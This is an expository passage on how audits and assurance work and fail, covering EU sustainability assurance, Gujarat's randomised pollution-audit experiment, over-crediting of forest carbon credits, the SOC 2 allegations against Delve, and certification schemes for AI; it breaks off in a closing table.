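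Before accepting the work, the practitioner has to decide whether readers will have access to the criteria and whether the criteria are suitable, which includes being relevant, complete and neutral. She then has to understand how the company decided which topics to report on, because a company can leave out its worst problem by calling it immaterial. She must also stay alert to fraud and to bias in management's choices.

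How much work an assurance practitioner does depends on the level of assurance. For limited assurance, she concentrates on the disclosures that are likely to contain a material misstatement. For reasonable assurance, she considers how each disclosure could be wrong, such as through missing sites or an incorrect conversion factor, and has to learn more about the company's controls. A limited assurance report must include a summary of the work she did.

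For a label like DWS's, the choice of criteria matters more than the level of assurance. A practitioner could have insisted on a different name, or on a test of whether managers used the ratings. Reasonable assurance on the 90% test would only have made the practitioner more confident that the ratings existed. The older general standard, ISAE 3000, already required suitable criteria, so practitioners could have made this judgement in 2021. ISSA 5000 gives them more guidance on how to make it.

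### Why the EU dropped reasonable assurance

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 required the companies it covered to obtain limited assurance on their sustainability reports. Lawmakers wanted the level of assurance eventually to be similar to that for financial accounts. The European Commission was to assess whether reasonable assurance was feasible and, if so, adopt standards for it by October 2028.

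In February 2025 the Commission proposed dropping that second step as part of the Omnibus, a package of cuts to reporting rules. It wanted to limit costs by making clear to companies that the law would not later force them to buy a more expensive form of assurance. The final version, adopted in early 2026, keeps limited assurance and removes the planned move to reasonable assurance. It also restricts the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, which exempts most of the companies the original directive would have covered.

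The dispute is partly about how many errors the extra work would find. Suppose a company has 40 factories, three of which understate their emissions, and a practitioner chooses factories to visit at random. She has a 28% chance of visiting at least one of the three if she visits four factories, and an 88% chance if she visits 20. The company pays for the 16 additional visits whether or not anything is wrong, and its staff have to prepare for them. A real practitioner would do better than chance by starting with the factories whose figures look odd, which narrows the gap between making four visits and making 20.

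Opponents of the stricter requirement can also argue that it would come too early. Much sustainability information consists of estimates from suppliers or forecasts for decades ahead, and checking a weak estimate more thoroughly doesn't make it precise. Companies might respond by publishing only what is easy to verify.

Supporters of stricter checks can reply that investors use these figures alongside audited accounts, and that many won't notice the difference in assurance. DWS's appeal to KPMG's audit shows how easily the two levels can be confused. The prospect of stricter checks also gave companies a reason to improve their systems in advance, and the EU has now removed that prospect. A compromise would require reasonable assurance for a few well-defined figures, such as emissions from a company's own chimneys, and limited assurance for the rest. ISSA 5000 allows both levels in one engagement,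 and companies can still buy more assurance than the law requires.

### Whether assurance improves the reports

*Evidence of Assurance Enhancing the Quality of Voluntary Environmental Disclosures* (Moroney, Windsor and Aw, 2012) scored the environmental disclosures of large Australian companies. Companies that had bought assurance scored significantly higher than those that hadn't, and there was no significant difference between those that used an accounting firm and those that used a consultancy. But the companies chose whether to buy assurance. A company that already kept careful records would find assurance cheaper and less risky, and it might have scored well without it.

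In *Corporate Social Responsibility Assurance and Reporting Quality*, Ballou, Chen and colleagues (2018) found that assurance was associated with more restatements, in which a company revises figures from an earlier sustainability report. Some restatements corrected errors, while others updated definitions, scope or methods. The association is better evidence that assurance practitioners find real problems, because a company that only wanted to look careful would have little reason to publish its past mistakes. So a company that never restates its figures may have excellent data or may have nobody checking it.

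These studies compared companies that had made different choices about assurance, so neither can fully separate the effect of assurance from other differences between the companies that buy it and those that don't. They also measured the quality of reports, and a company can report its emissions more accurately without reducing them.

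## Pollution audits in Gujarat and forest carbon credits: what changes when the audited party pays

A company usually chooses and pays the auditors who check its claims, and decides whether to hire them again, so they have a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where four economists worked with the pollution regulator to change the arrangement for a random half of a group of industrial plants.

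### How plants bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

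Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audit reports unreliable, even though the scheme had strong safeguards on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but proper sampling and lab work at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the results.

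### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, 240 plants stayed in the old system and 233 entered a new one. In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks of the original reading.

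In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at a sample of plants in the old system. They didn't warn the auditors or give the results to the regulator. They could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

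### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the old system reported that 93% of plants met it, and 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, only 19% of plants fell in that range and 59% were over the limit.

Readings can cluster just below a limit without auditors lying, because plants might clean their smoke just enough to comply, or the authorities might have set the limit close to what plants already emitted. But in either case the back-checks would have clustered there too, and they didn't. The back-checks also found more plants with very low pollution than the auditors reported, perhaps because an auditor could write down a number just under the limit without measuring anything.

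These figures limit how much evidence a passing report could provide that a plant complied. If the back-checks were right, 41 of every 100 plants complied. Even if the auditors correctly passed all 41, they must also have passed 52 of the 59 that didn't comply, or 88%. A passing report was therefore at most 1.13 times as likely for a plant within the limit as for one over it.

The new system made the reports much more accurate. The first three rows of this table cover all the air and water pollutants in the comparison.

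| | Plant hired the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

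False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, though auditors still placed too many plants just under the particulate limit.

The same auditors reported differently under the new system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system than at one that had hired it.

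### What happened to emissions

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the overall difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the top 1% of readings are capped. However, those plants had a history of violations, and their high readings were probably real.

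The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many remained over the limit. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. A truthful report therefore exposed the worst polluters to the greatest risk of these penalties. If the regulator had ignored the reports, plants would have had little reason to clean up.

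### Which parts of the package worked

Every plant in the new system received the whole package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, back-checks and bonuses. There is weaker evidence that the bonuses contributed. When they began, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, with no similar jump in the old one, though something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that a recent back-check made auditors more accurate at plants in the old system.

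The measures probably depended on each other. An auditor could accept a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checked the readings. Back-checks would be less effective if plants could still reward lenient auditors with more business. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling.

The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the back-checks might start colluding with the auditors. About three in ten plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, but they describe these figures as far from definitive.

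Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the research. India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the rules' success will depend on enforcement, funding, and the auditors' capacity and independence.

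Elsewhere, governments have mostly chosen weaker remedies. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of public companies under the PCAOB's oversight but let companies keep choosing them. Three former SEC chairmen had supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but this did not become law. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

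The researchers suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs months to understand the client, because assigning a new one every year would be wasteful. Longer assignments would make sense for frontier AI developers, whose systems are at least as hard to understand as a company's accounts. Under the White House accord, however, the developers will hire their own auditors.

### How a forest earns carbon credits

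The auditors in Gujarat reported false measurements. With forest carbon credits, a claim can be badly wrong even if every measurement is correct.

A carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has removed from the air or kept out of it. Companies buy credits to offset their emissions. Many credits come from REDD+ projects, which protect tropical forests from clearing and damage. Most of the projects in the research below follow the rules of Verra, which runs the largest registry of voluntary carbon credits.

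The developer of a project first estimates a baseline, the amount of forest that the area would lose without the project. In the first generation of projects, the developer typically measured past deforestation in a nearby "reference area" and used it to forecast future losses. The baseline then usually stayed fixed for ten years. As the project runs, the developer measures how much forest the area actually loses. A verifier accredited by Verra checks the calculation, and the developer can sell the resulting credits. Leaving out some deductions, the calculation is:

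credits = (baseline loss − actual loss) × tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare

Suppose a developer protects a forest where clearing a hectare would release 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and earns one credit for each tonne not released. The baseline, or expected loss without the project, is 1,000 hectares a year. Satellite images show a loss of 300, so the developer earns 700 × 400, or 280,000 credits. If the forest is so remote that it would have lost only 400 hectares without the project, the project saved 100 hectares, which is worth 40,000 credits. The other 240,000 credits come from the inflated baseline.

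The verifier could check every satellite image, measure the trees and repeat the arithmetic without finding a mistake. The developer would earn the same 280,000 credits even if the forest would have lost the same 300 hectares without the project. If credits sell for $5 each, every extra hectare of forest loss in the baseline is worth $2,000 a year to the developer.

### Comparing projects with other forests

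Nobody can observe what a protected forest would have lost without protection, but researchers can estimate it from similar forests that had no project. West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, did this for projects in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia. They used "synthetic controls", which are weighted combinations of unprotected areas. For example, if a site's losses before the project closely matched a mixture of 60% of area A and 40% of area B, they could use the mixture's later losses to estimate what the site would have lost without the project.

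The published study found some evidence of reduced deforestation at eight of 26 sites. Eighteen projects had enough public information to compare the controls with the developers' baselines. The developers had expected these projects to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the University of Cambridge's *Millions of carbon credits are generated by overestimating forest preservation* reports that the controls supported only 5.4 million, or 6%. An earlier version of the study found that buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset emissions.

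### Verra's reply and later tests

Verra objected in *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) that the researchers had analysed only about a quarter of its registered projects. It also argued that some controls were hundreds of kilometres from the project and faced different pressures, and that researchers can change the results by choosing different controls. In an earlier review, Verra had said that it issues credits for actual reductions, not developers' predictions. The formula does use the forest's actual losses, but the baseline is still a prediction.

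Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, made a more detailed case against the study. One of the critics sat on a Verra advisory group. They found that three of the four controls for a rainforest project in Congo were mostly savanna. The project was meant to stop logging in a logging concession, but none of its controls had a concession. Only six of 30 sites passed both of the critics' stricter tests of whether the controls had matched the trend at the project site before the project began.

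They also objected to the satellite data. If a map detects a fraction d of real deforestation and wrongly marks a fraction f of intact forest as cleared, then:

measured difference = true difference × (d − f)

The same correction applies to a classifier's missed cases and false alarms. A project that saved 100 hectares would appear to have saved 83 using the map makers' own error rates for wet tropical forest, but only 11 using rates from a study of drier parts of Africa. Poor data could therefore hide much of a project's benefit in some places.

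Mitchard and colleagues also found two calculation errors. West and colleagues had compared their estimates with the number of credits developers expected rather than the smaller number they received, and had used the wrong period to convert hectares into credits. Correcting both errors raises the share of credits supported from about 6% to 10%, which is still very low.

Later studies used different methods and larger samples, and they also found far too many credits.

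| Study | Projects compared | Share of the claimed benefit that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues, 2023 | 18 | 6% of expected credits |
| Tang and colleagues, 2025 | 52 | 13% of credits |
| Swinfield and colleagues, 2026 | 44 | 9% of avoided deforestation |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, 2026 | 23 | 26% of avoided deforestation |

The second row comes from *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), except for the percentage, which comes from Eos' *REDD+ Results and Realities*. The four studies aren't independent. They share many projects, and *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations that include results from the other three groups. West also co-wrote that paper.

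Swinfield and colleagues tested the complaint about satellite data by comparing an independent EU map with the developers' own maps in 36 project areas. The EU map showed a median forest loss of 0.26% a year, compared with 0.17% in the developers' maps, so it did not generally miss deforestation that the developers had found. However, West and colleagues had used a different map, and Swinfield's team couldn't repeat the test in the reference areas because project documents didn't report deforestation there.

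In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a local factor missing from the data could explain the gap between their estimates and the developers' claims. The strongest factor they had measured was travel time to the nearest town. A hidden factor just as strong could close that gap for 10 of 23 projects, including five that had claimed less than they achieved. Even a factor three times as strong would leave six projects with inflated claims.

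Swinfield and colleagues later reached a more favorable conclusion about the projects, finding that 36 of 44 had reduced deforestation, although the effect was often too small to be statistically certain. Together, the projects claimed 10.7 times the benefit that the evidence supported, or about 4 times without the nine that issued the most credits.

### An honest verifier with the wrong baseline

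Project developers choose and pay the auditors who verify their carbon credits, so these auditors have the same conflict of interest as those in Gujarat. Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles examined 95 Verra projects that earlier research had found to exaggerate their benefits. They found that 64% of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024 had validated at least one of these projects, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025). Giles told Mongabay that this was "evidence of a structural problem with the auditing program".

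The 64% figure shows that the problem wasn't limited to a few bad firms, but it isn't an error rate. If a tenth of all projects were exaggerated, an auditor who approved ten at random would have a 65% chance of approving at least one exaggerated project. The figure also doesn't show whether the auditors were lenient or had correctly applied bad rules.

The two problems need different remedies. In Gujarat, the law set the limit and auditors misreported the pollution, so better incentives made the reports more accurate. In the forest example, Verra could assign the verifier at random, pay them from a central pool and have their work back-checked, but if the rules allowed the baseline, both the verifier and the back-checker would still approve all 280,000 credits.

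In practice the two problems overlap. Most of Verra's older methods required the reference area to face similar pressures to the project, and a strict verifier could have rejected a poor match. One project in Peru used a reference area right outside its boundary, but the average travel time was 13.8 hours there and 25.5 hours inside the project, and the reference area was 78% forested while the project was 95% forested. A verifier who wanted more work from the developer had a reason to accept the match. These studies can't show how much of the excess came from lenient verifiers and how much came from the rules.

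California's forest offset programme shows that bad criteria can cause over-crediting even when a public regulator sets them. The state compared the carbon in each forest with an average for a broad region. A type of forest that naturally holds more carbon could therefore earn credits for exceeding that average, whatever its owner did. *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* recalculated the averages using more similar forests, and estimated that about 29% of the credits it analysed were excess.

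### New rules for baselines

Verra published a new method for REDD+ projects in November 2023. Developers no longer choose reference areas, and Verra manages the baselines using data from providers with no direct financial stake in the number of credits. Ecosystem Marketplace's *REDD can be high quality* explains that each project receives a share of the deforestation expected across the country, so the baselines can't add up to more than the national total. This should prevent the worst exaggeration, and it gives a lenient verifier less to overlook. But the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* reported in April 2026 that the new generation of methods was not yet fully in use.

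The new baselines are still forecasts that assume deforestation will continue at its recent average rate. If a country has been losing 10,000 hectares a year and Verra allocates 4% of that to the project in the earlier example, the baseline is now 400 hectares, which is correct. If a new law then halves deforestation across the country, the forest would lose only 200 hectares without the project. If it loses 150 hectares with the project, the developer has saved 50 hectares but earns credits for 250. Governments and developers might also be more eager to join when they expect deforestation to fall.

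Swinfield and colleagues would instead issue credits only after comparing each project with similar unprotected forests over the same period. Developers would no longer know in advance what level of deforestation they had to stay below to earn credits. Projects would also earn far fewer credits, so buyers would have to pay more per credit to keep the same forests standing.

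## SOC 2 and the Delve allegations: what an attestation report proves

Businesses that hand their data to a software supplier can rarely inspect its systems, so many ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report instead. An accounting firm examines how the supplier protects its systems and its customers' data, then signs an opinion. The supplier chooses and pays the firm, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform. But the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules and writes the criteria, so the supplier can't define security however it likes.

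Companies that sell AI products also show customers their SOC 2 reports. A buyer who treats one as evidence about safety needs to know what the auditor examined.

### How the examination works

Management first decides which service the report will cover and which categories to include. Security is required, while availability, confidentiality, privacy, and processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and accurately) are optional. Each category has broad aims called "trust services criteria". One is that the company gives people access only to what they need and removes it when they leave. The AICPA adds more detailed "points of focus", but Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls can meet the criteria without addressing every point.

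Management then describes the system and selects the controls meant to meet the criteria. One company might review everybody's access monthly and another once a year, and an auditor could accept both. The description can leave out controls that a cloud provider runs, and it can list tasks that customers must do themselves, such as reporting that an employee has left. Management also signs an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable.

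For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the company's description of its system is fair and whether its controls were well designed on a single date. For a Type 2 report, she also tests whether the controls operated effectively over a period, usually three to twelve months. A company that started reviewing access the day before the examination could get a clean Type 1 report, but it would have no record of reviews for a Type 2 auditor to test.

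For a control that runs many times, the auditor tests a sample. If two of 25 access reviews were late, she records two exceptions and decides whether the company still met the criterion, perhaps because another control caught the same problem. A company can have exceptions and still receive an unqualified opinion, which means that everything was right in all material respects. If the company failed to meet one or more criteria, she would normally qualify the opinion. If the failures were pervasive, she would give an adverse opinion, and if she couldn't get enough evidence, she might decline to give one. The auditor's opinion gives reasonable assurance, the stronger of the two levels of assurance.

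The finished report has five parts, and the accusations against Delve are largely about who wrote which of them.

| Part | Who should write it |
|---|---|
| Opinion | The auditor |
| Assertion | Management, often from the auditor's template |
| Description of the system | Management |
| Controls, tests and results | Management lists the controls; the auditor designs the tests and reports the results |
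| Other information, such as a reply to an exception | Management |

The fourth part is the most useful to a careful customer because it shows what the auditor did and where a control failed. Many customers never read it. One former Delve client recalled that quite a few large companies just ticked a box without opening its report.

### When the company supplies the evidence

Most of the evidence in a SOC 2 examination is compliance metadata from the company under examination: tickets, screenshots, settings and lists of users. AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, requires an auditor who relies on information from the company to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. The auditor must also decide whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit. AS 1105 covers audits of public companies'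 accounts, not SOC 2, but the AICPA's standard for examinations, AT-C 205, has a similar requirement.

AS 1105 also treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains herself as more reliable than evidence she gets through someone else. For example, a screenshot of active users might come from a page filtered to hide contractors. The auditor could watch an employee produce the list and check the filter, or get read-only access and produce the list herself.

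Accuracy and completeness need tests that run in opposite directions. To test accuracy, an auditor starts with a ticket that records an account's removal and checks that nobody can still log in with that account. To test completeness, she has to start with a source other than the tickets.

The AICPA is revising its attestation standards. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* describes two drafts from early 2026, on which comments were due by 30 June. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* says the drafts could make auditors check more closely whether company records are complete and reliable, though the final text may differ.

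### Twenty-five access reviews

A hypothetical software company has 1,000 accounts that can open customer data. Its control requires a manager to review every account each quarter, and each review produces a ticket. The ticketing system takes its list of accounts from the personnel department, which has records for 900 employees. Nobody has ever reviewed the other 100 accounts, which belong to contractors, automated programs and people who left a business the company bought.

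The auditor picks 25 of the quarter's 900 tickets at random. Each one has a manager's name, a date and a decision, so she records no exceptions.

Her sample is decent evidence against widespread defects. If a fifth of the tickets were defective, she would have had less than a 0.4% chance of drawing 25 good ones (0.8²⁵). The sample is weaker evidence against occasional lapses, because if 5% of the tickets were defective, she would still draw 25 good ones 28% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, up to about 11% of the tickets could be defective.

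But the 100 forgotten accounts have no tickets, so her sample can't include them. The sample would look the same if those accounts didn't exist, so its likelihood ratio on whether they exist is exactly 1. A bigger sample of tickets wouldn't help.

| What the auditor checks | Chance of finding an unreviewed account |
|---|---|
| 25 of the 900 tickets | 0% |
| All 900 tickets | 0% |
| 25 of the 1,000 accounts in the system itself | 93% |
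| All 1,000 accounts, matched against the tickets | 100% |

The last check also takes the least work, since a computer can match the two lists in seconds. Matching matters more when few accounts are missing. If the company had forgotten only ten, a random sample of 25 accounts would include at least one of them 22% of the time.

Even a perfect match between the two lists can miss accounts, depending on where the list of accounts came from. If management left an old server out of the system description, its accounts appear in neither list. The cloud provider's bill might reveal the server.

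The tickets may also be poor evidence that managers thought about what they approved. If one manager closed 60 tickets in two minutes, an auditor who checked 25 one by one might miss it, but an auditor who sorted all 900 by time would see it.

### What was in the leaked drafts

Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other certificates quickly. It went through the accelerator Y Combinator and raised $32 million in July 2025 at a valuation of $300 million.

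In late December 2025, hundreds of Delve's clients received an email claiming that their audit reports were fraudulent and that a Delve spreadsheet linking to them was open to anyone. Delve's chief executive replied that human error had exposed a document with links to "draft audit reports", but that the accusation of fraud was false and the clients' reports were valid. On 19 March 2026, an anonymous client who had exchanged information with people at other clients published an analysis of the leak in *Delve*, under the name DeepDelver (2026).

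Of the 575 leaked files, 494 were SOC 2 reports, including 259 of Type 2. The other 81 concerned ISO 27001, an international security standard. DeepDelver searched the SOC 2 reports for particular sentences. A sentence about an "Endpoint Security Solution" and a clumsy one about cloud infrastructure each appeared in 493 of the 494 reports, and an ungrammatical one about security policies appeared in 492.

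Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, describes 493 nearly identical reports, but that number counts files that share a sentence. DeepDelver also makes the broader claim that only the client's signature, short description, network diagram and organisation chart varied, but the count doesn't establish it.

Shared sentences are weak evidence of fraud, since honest reports on companies with the same software and controls would also share many sentences. The identical test results are much harder to explain. Auditors can test some controls only if a particular event occurs, and when it doesn't, they normally note that in the report. In all 259 Type 2 drafts, the auditor's results recorded that there had been no security incidents, no significant changes to key staff roles and no customer departures.

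A small company could plausibly go three months without a security incident. But even if each of 259 separate companies had a 99% chance of keeping every customer, the chance that all of them did would be only 7%. The same is true if each had a 99% chance of no significant change in roles. The sentence on incidents was also missing the same word in every draft ("because there no security incidents").

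One control was that the company maintained cybersecurity insurance. In all 259 drafts, the result was that the auditor could not test this control because no incidents had occurred. But an auditor can test it without an incident, by asking for the policy.

DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the tests, the results and the auditor's favourable conclusion, although the clients had not yet supplied a description, a diagram or a signature.

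The remaining accusations rest more on the clients' own experience. DeepDelver describes forms pre-filled with board minutes, risk assessments and security exercises that clients could accept with a click, and a public "trust page" that listed security measures before the client had done any work. Delve also allegedly marked training and device checks as complete for employees who had done neither. The client's final price of $6,000 covered SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which experts try to break into a system. DeepDelver says the test never happened. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the test, it would have paid only $30 an hour.

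The writer is anonymous and has a grievance, having lost deals when customers asked hard questions. The writer also admits that their company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate, sent false answers to a customer and, in DeepDelver's words, "kept our mouths shut". These damaging admissions make the account more credible, though less than they would if the writer were named.

### Delve's reply

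Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues reports or produces fake evidence. It describes Delve as an automation platform and says that independent, licensed auditors do the testing, give the opinion and issue the final report. Delve says clients can choose their own auditor or one from its network, and that the pre-filled minutes and policies are templates that clients are responsible for correcting. It also says the reports resemble each other because most compliance platforms use a fixed set of controls, and that the report templates come from the auditors.

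This is a good explanation for identical descriptions of controls but a poor one for identical findings about whether customers left, since a standard can't determine that in advance. Delve's best defence is that the leaked files were drafts. Delve says clients receive a draft to edit before the auditors test the controls, so the favourable results could have been placeholders that auditors later replaced. That would be risky, because an auditor in a hurry might leave the placeholders in, but it would not be fraud if the auditor did the tests.

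| Question | What the documents support | What remains contested |
|---|---|---|
| Did Delve's reports share a template? | Yes, and Delve accepts that it uses templates | Whether the overlap was greater than is normal in the industry |
| Were conclusions written in advance? | Some drafts had conclusions before the client had described its system | Whether auditors replaced or confirmed them |
| Did auditors test the controls? | The drafts can't show this | DeepDelver alleges that they rubber-stamped the reports; Delve denies it |
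| Was evidence fabricated? | Delve supplied pre-filled minutes and forms | Whether these were examples to edit, and whether Delve filled in checks nobody had done |

The signed reports and the auditors' working papers could settle most of this. If the final reports list different numbers of incidents and departed customers, and the working papers show how the auditors got those numbers, the drafts were only sloppy. If all 259 final reports kept the sentence with the missing word, it would be hard to believe anyone had read them closely.

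A second DeepDelver count also can't show whether clients had the controls they listed. Oliver reports in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that 321 of 322 public trust pages listed identical SOC 2 controls. Clients who had those controls would publish the same page as clients who had none of them.

### What happened next

The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Y Combinator quietly dropped the company. This damaged Delve's reputation, but it isn't an independent finding about the audits. Y Combinator may have acted on the same public accusations, and Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that by then Delve had also been accused, separately, of taking open-source code.

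The same caution applies to the customers who left. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* lists Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x among clients that announced moves to rival platforms. But Lovable said it moved in late 2025, "before any of this came to light", in a statement quoted in bsykes's *The Delve Scandal*.

Delve later offered every client a free second audit by an independent firm and a free penetration test, and promised to label its templates more clearly. A second audit could reveal a good deal about a client's current security, but not whether the first auditor did the job properly. Clients who suspect they would fail also have a reason not to ask for one.

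The accusations have reached court indirectly, through one of several lawsuits over a data breach at Mercor, which hires gig workers to train AI. The suit, which compliancehub.wiki lists as *White and Beltran v. Mercor.io Corp.*, also names Delve and a company called Berrie AI. According to ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle, Delve had certified Berrie's compliance with certain industry standards. Delve would presumably reject that description, because it says auditors do all the certifying. The complaint's claims are also only allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on them.

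The AICPA has announced that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, but it did not name Delve. It can act against its members if they broke professional standards, and it can refer unlicensed firms to state regulators. It has no authority over a software company that prepares accountants' paperwork.

The AICPA has also changed how accounting firms check each other. Firms in its programme undergo peer review every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that a May 2026 alert warned reviewers that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If reviewers see warning signs, such as implausibly fast audits, they may select several engagements, often about five, and compare them. If the reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across engagements,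 the firm has not followed professional standards.

Comparing files is a sensible response because a copied report can look normal on its own. If a firm copied half its reports from one template, a random sample of five would include at least two copies 81% of the time. But a firm could defeat the comparison by having a language model reword each report. Peer reviewers mostly examine other accountants' files, whereas the back-checkers in Gujarat measured the smoke themselves. Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out that new firms can also sell reports before their first review.

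Tighter supervision might not have prevented this kind of problem. Oliver, an accountant, compares the allegations with the case of BF Borgers, an audit firm that the SEC accused of fabricating audit documentation behind more than 1,500 filings. The PCAOB oversaw the firm's audits of public companies. Its inspectors had found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 audits they reviewed, and the firm still went on working for years.

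Companies can also repeat claims from an unreliable report in other documents. Chio, whose company sells software for vetting suppliers, writes that at least one public company reportedly relied on a Delve report when it advertised its "SOC 2 Type II audited" status in SEC filings.

### Certificates for AI

Even a flawless SOC 2 report provides little evidence about how an AI model behaves. For the chatbot company, it could support the claim that only authorised staff can open customers' conversations. It would not normally cover whether the chatbot helps people write password-stealing software. Processing integrity is the closest SOC 2 category, but it concerns whether processing is complete and accurate, which it can be even when the request is harmful.

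The AICPA has proposed an update to the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*), and KPMG expects the new version to cover emerging technologies such as AI. A separate proposal would change what management has to include in its description (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). For now, companies that want a certificate about AI need something other than SOC 2.

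ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for the policies, responsibilities and routines with which an organisation governs its use of AI, together called an AI management system. A certified organisation has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. It largely decides for itself how much risk to accept. Suppose the chatbot company finds that its filter misses 40% of harmful requests, records the risk, has a senior manager accept it and plans to improve the filter next year. The company could still qualify for a certificate, because the certifier checks whether it manages the risk systematically, but sets no maximum failure rate for the filter.

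ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, including what their auditors must know and how much time an audit should take. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The American one, ANAB, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that obtained its own the following May. Other firms have since been accredited, including the accounting firm Aprio, as reported in O'Bannon (2026), *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*. Accreditation makes it less likely that a certifier is incompetent or a shell company, but it doesn't add any testing of AI models.

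AIUC-1, a certification from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), does involve testing. It covers AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending email or changing records. Auditors examine an agent's safeguards once a year, and agents undergo technical tests every quarter. In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes it as a SOC 2 examination paired with AIUC-1 certification and calls it a promising step, though her firm sells this kind of work. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*.

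| Scheme | What a clean result supports | What it leaves open about the model |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type 1 | The company had suitable controls on one date | Almost everything |
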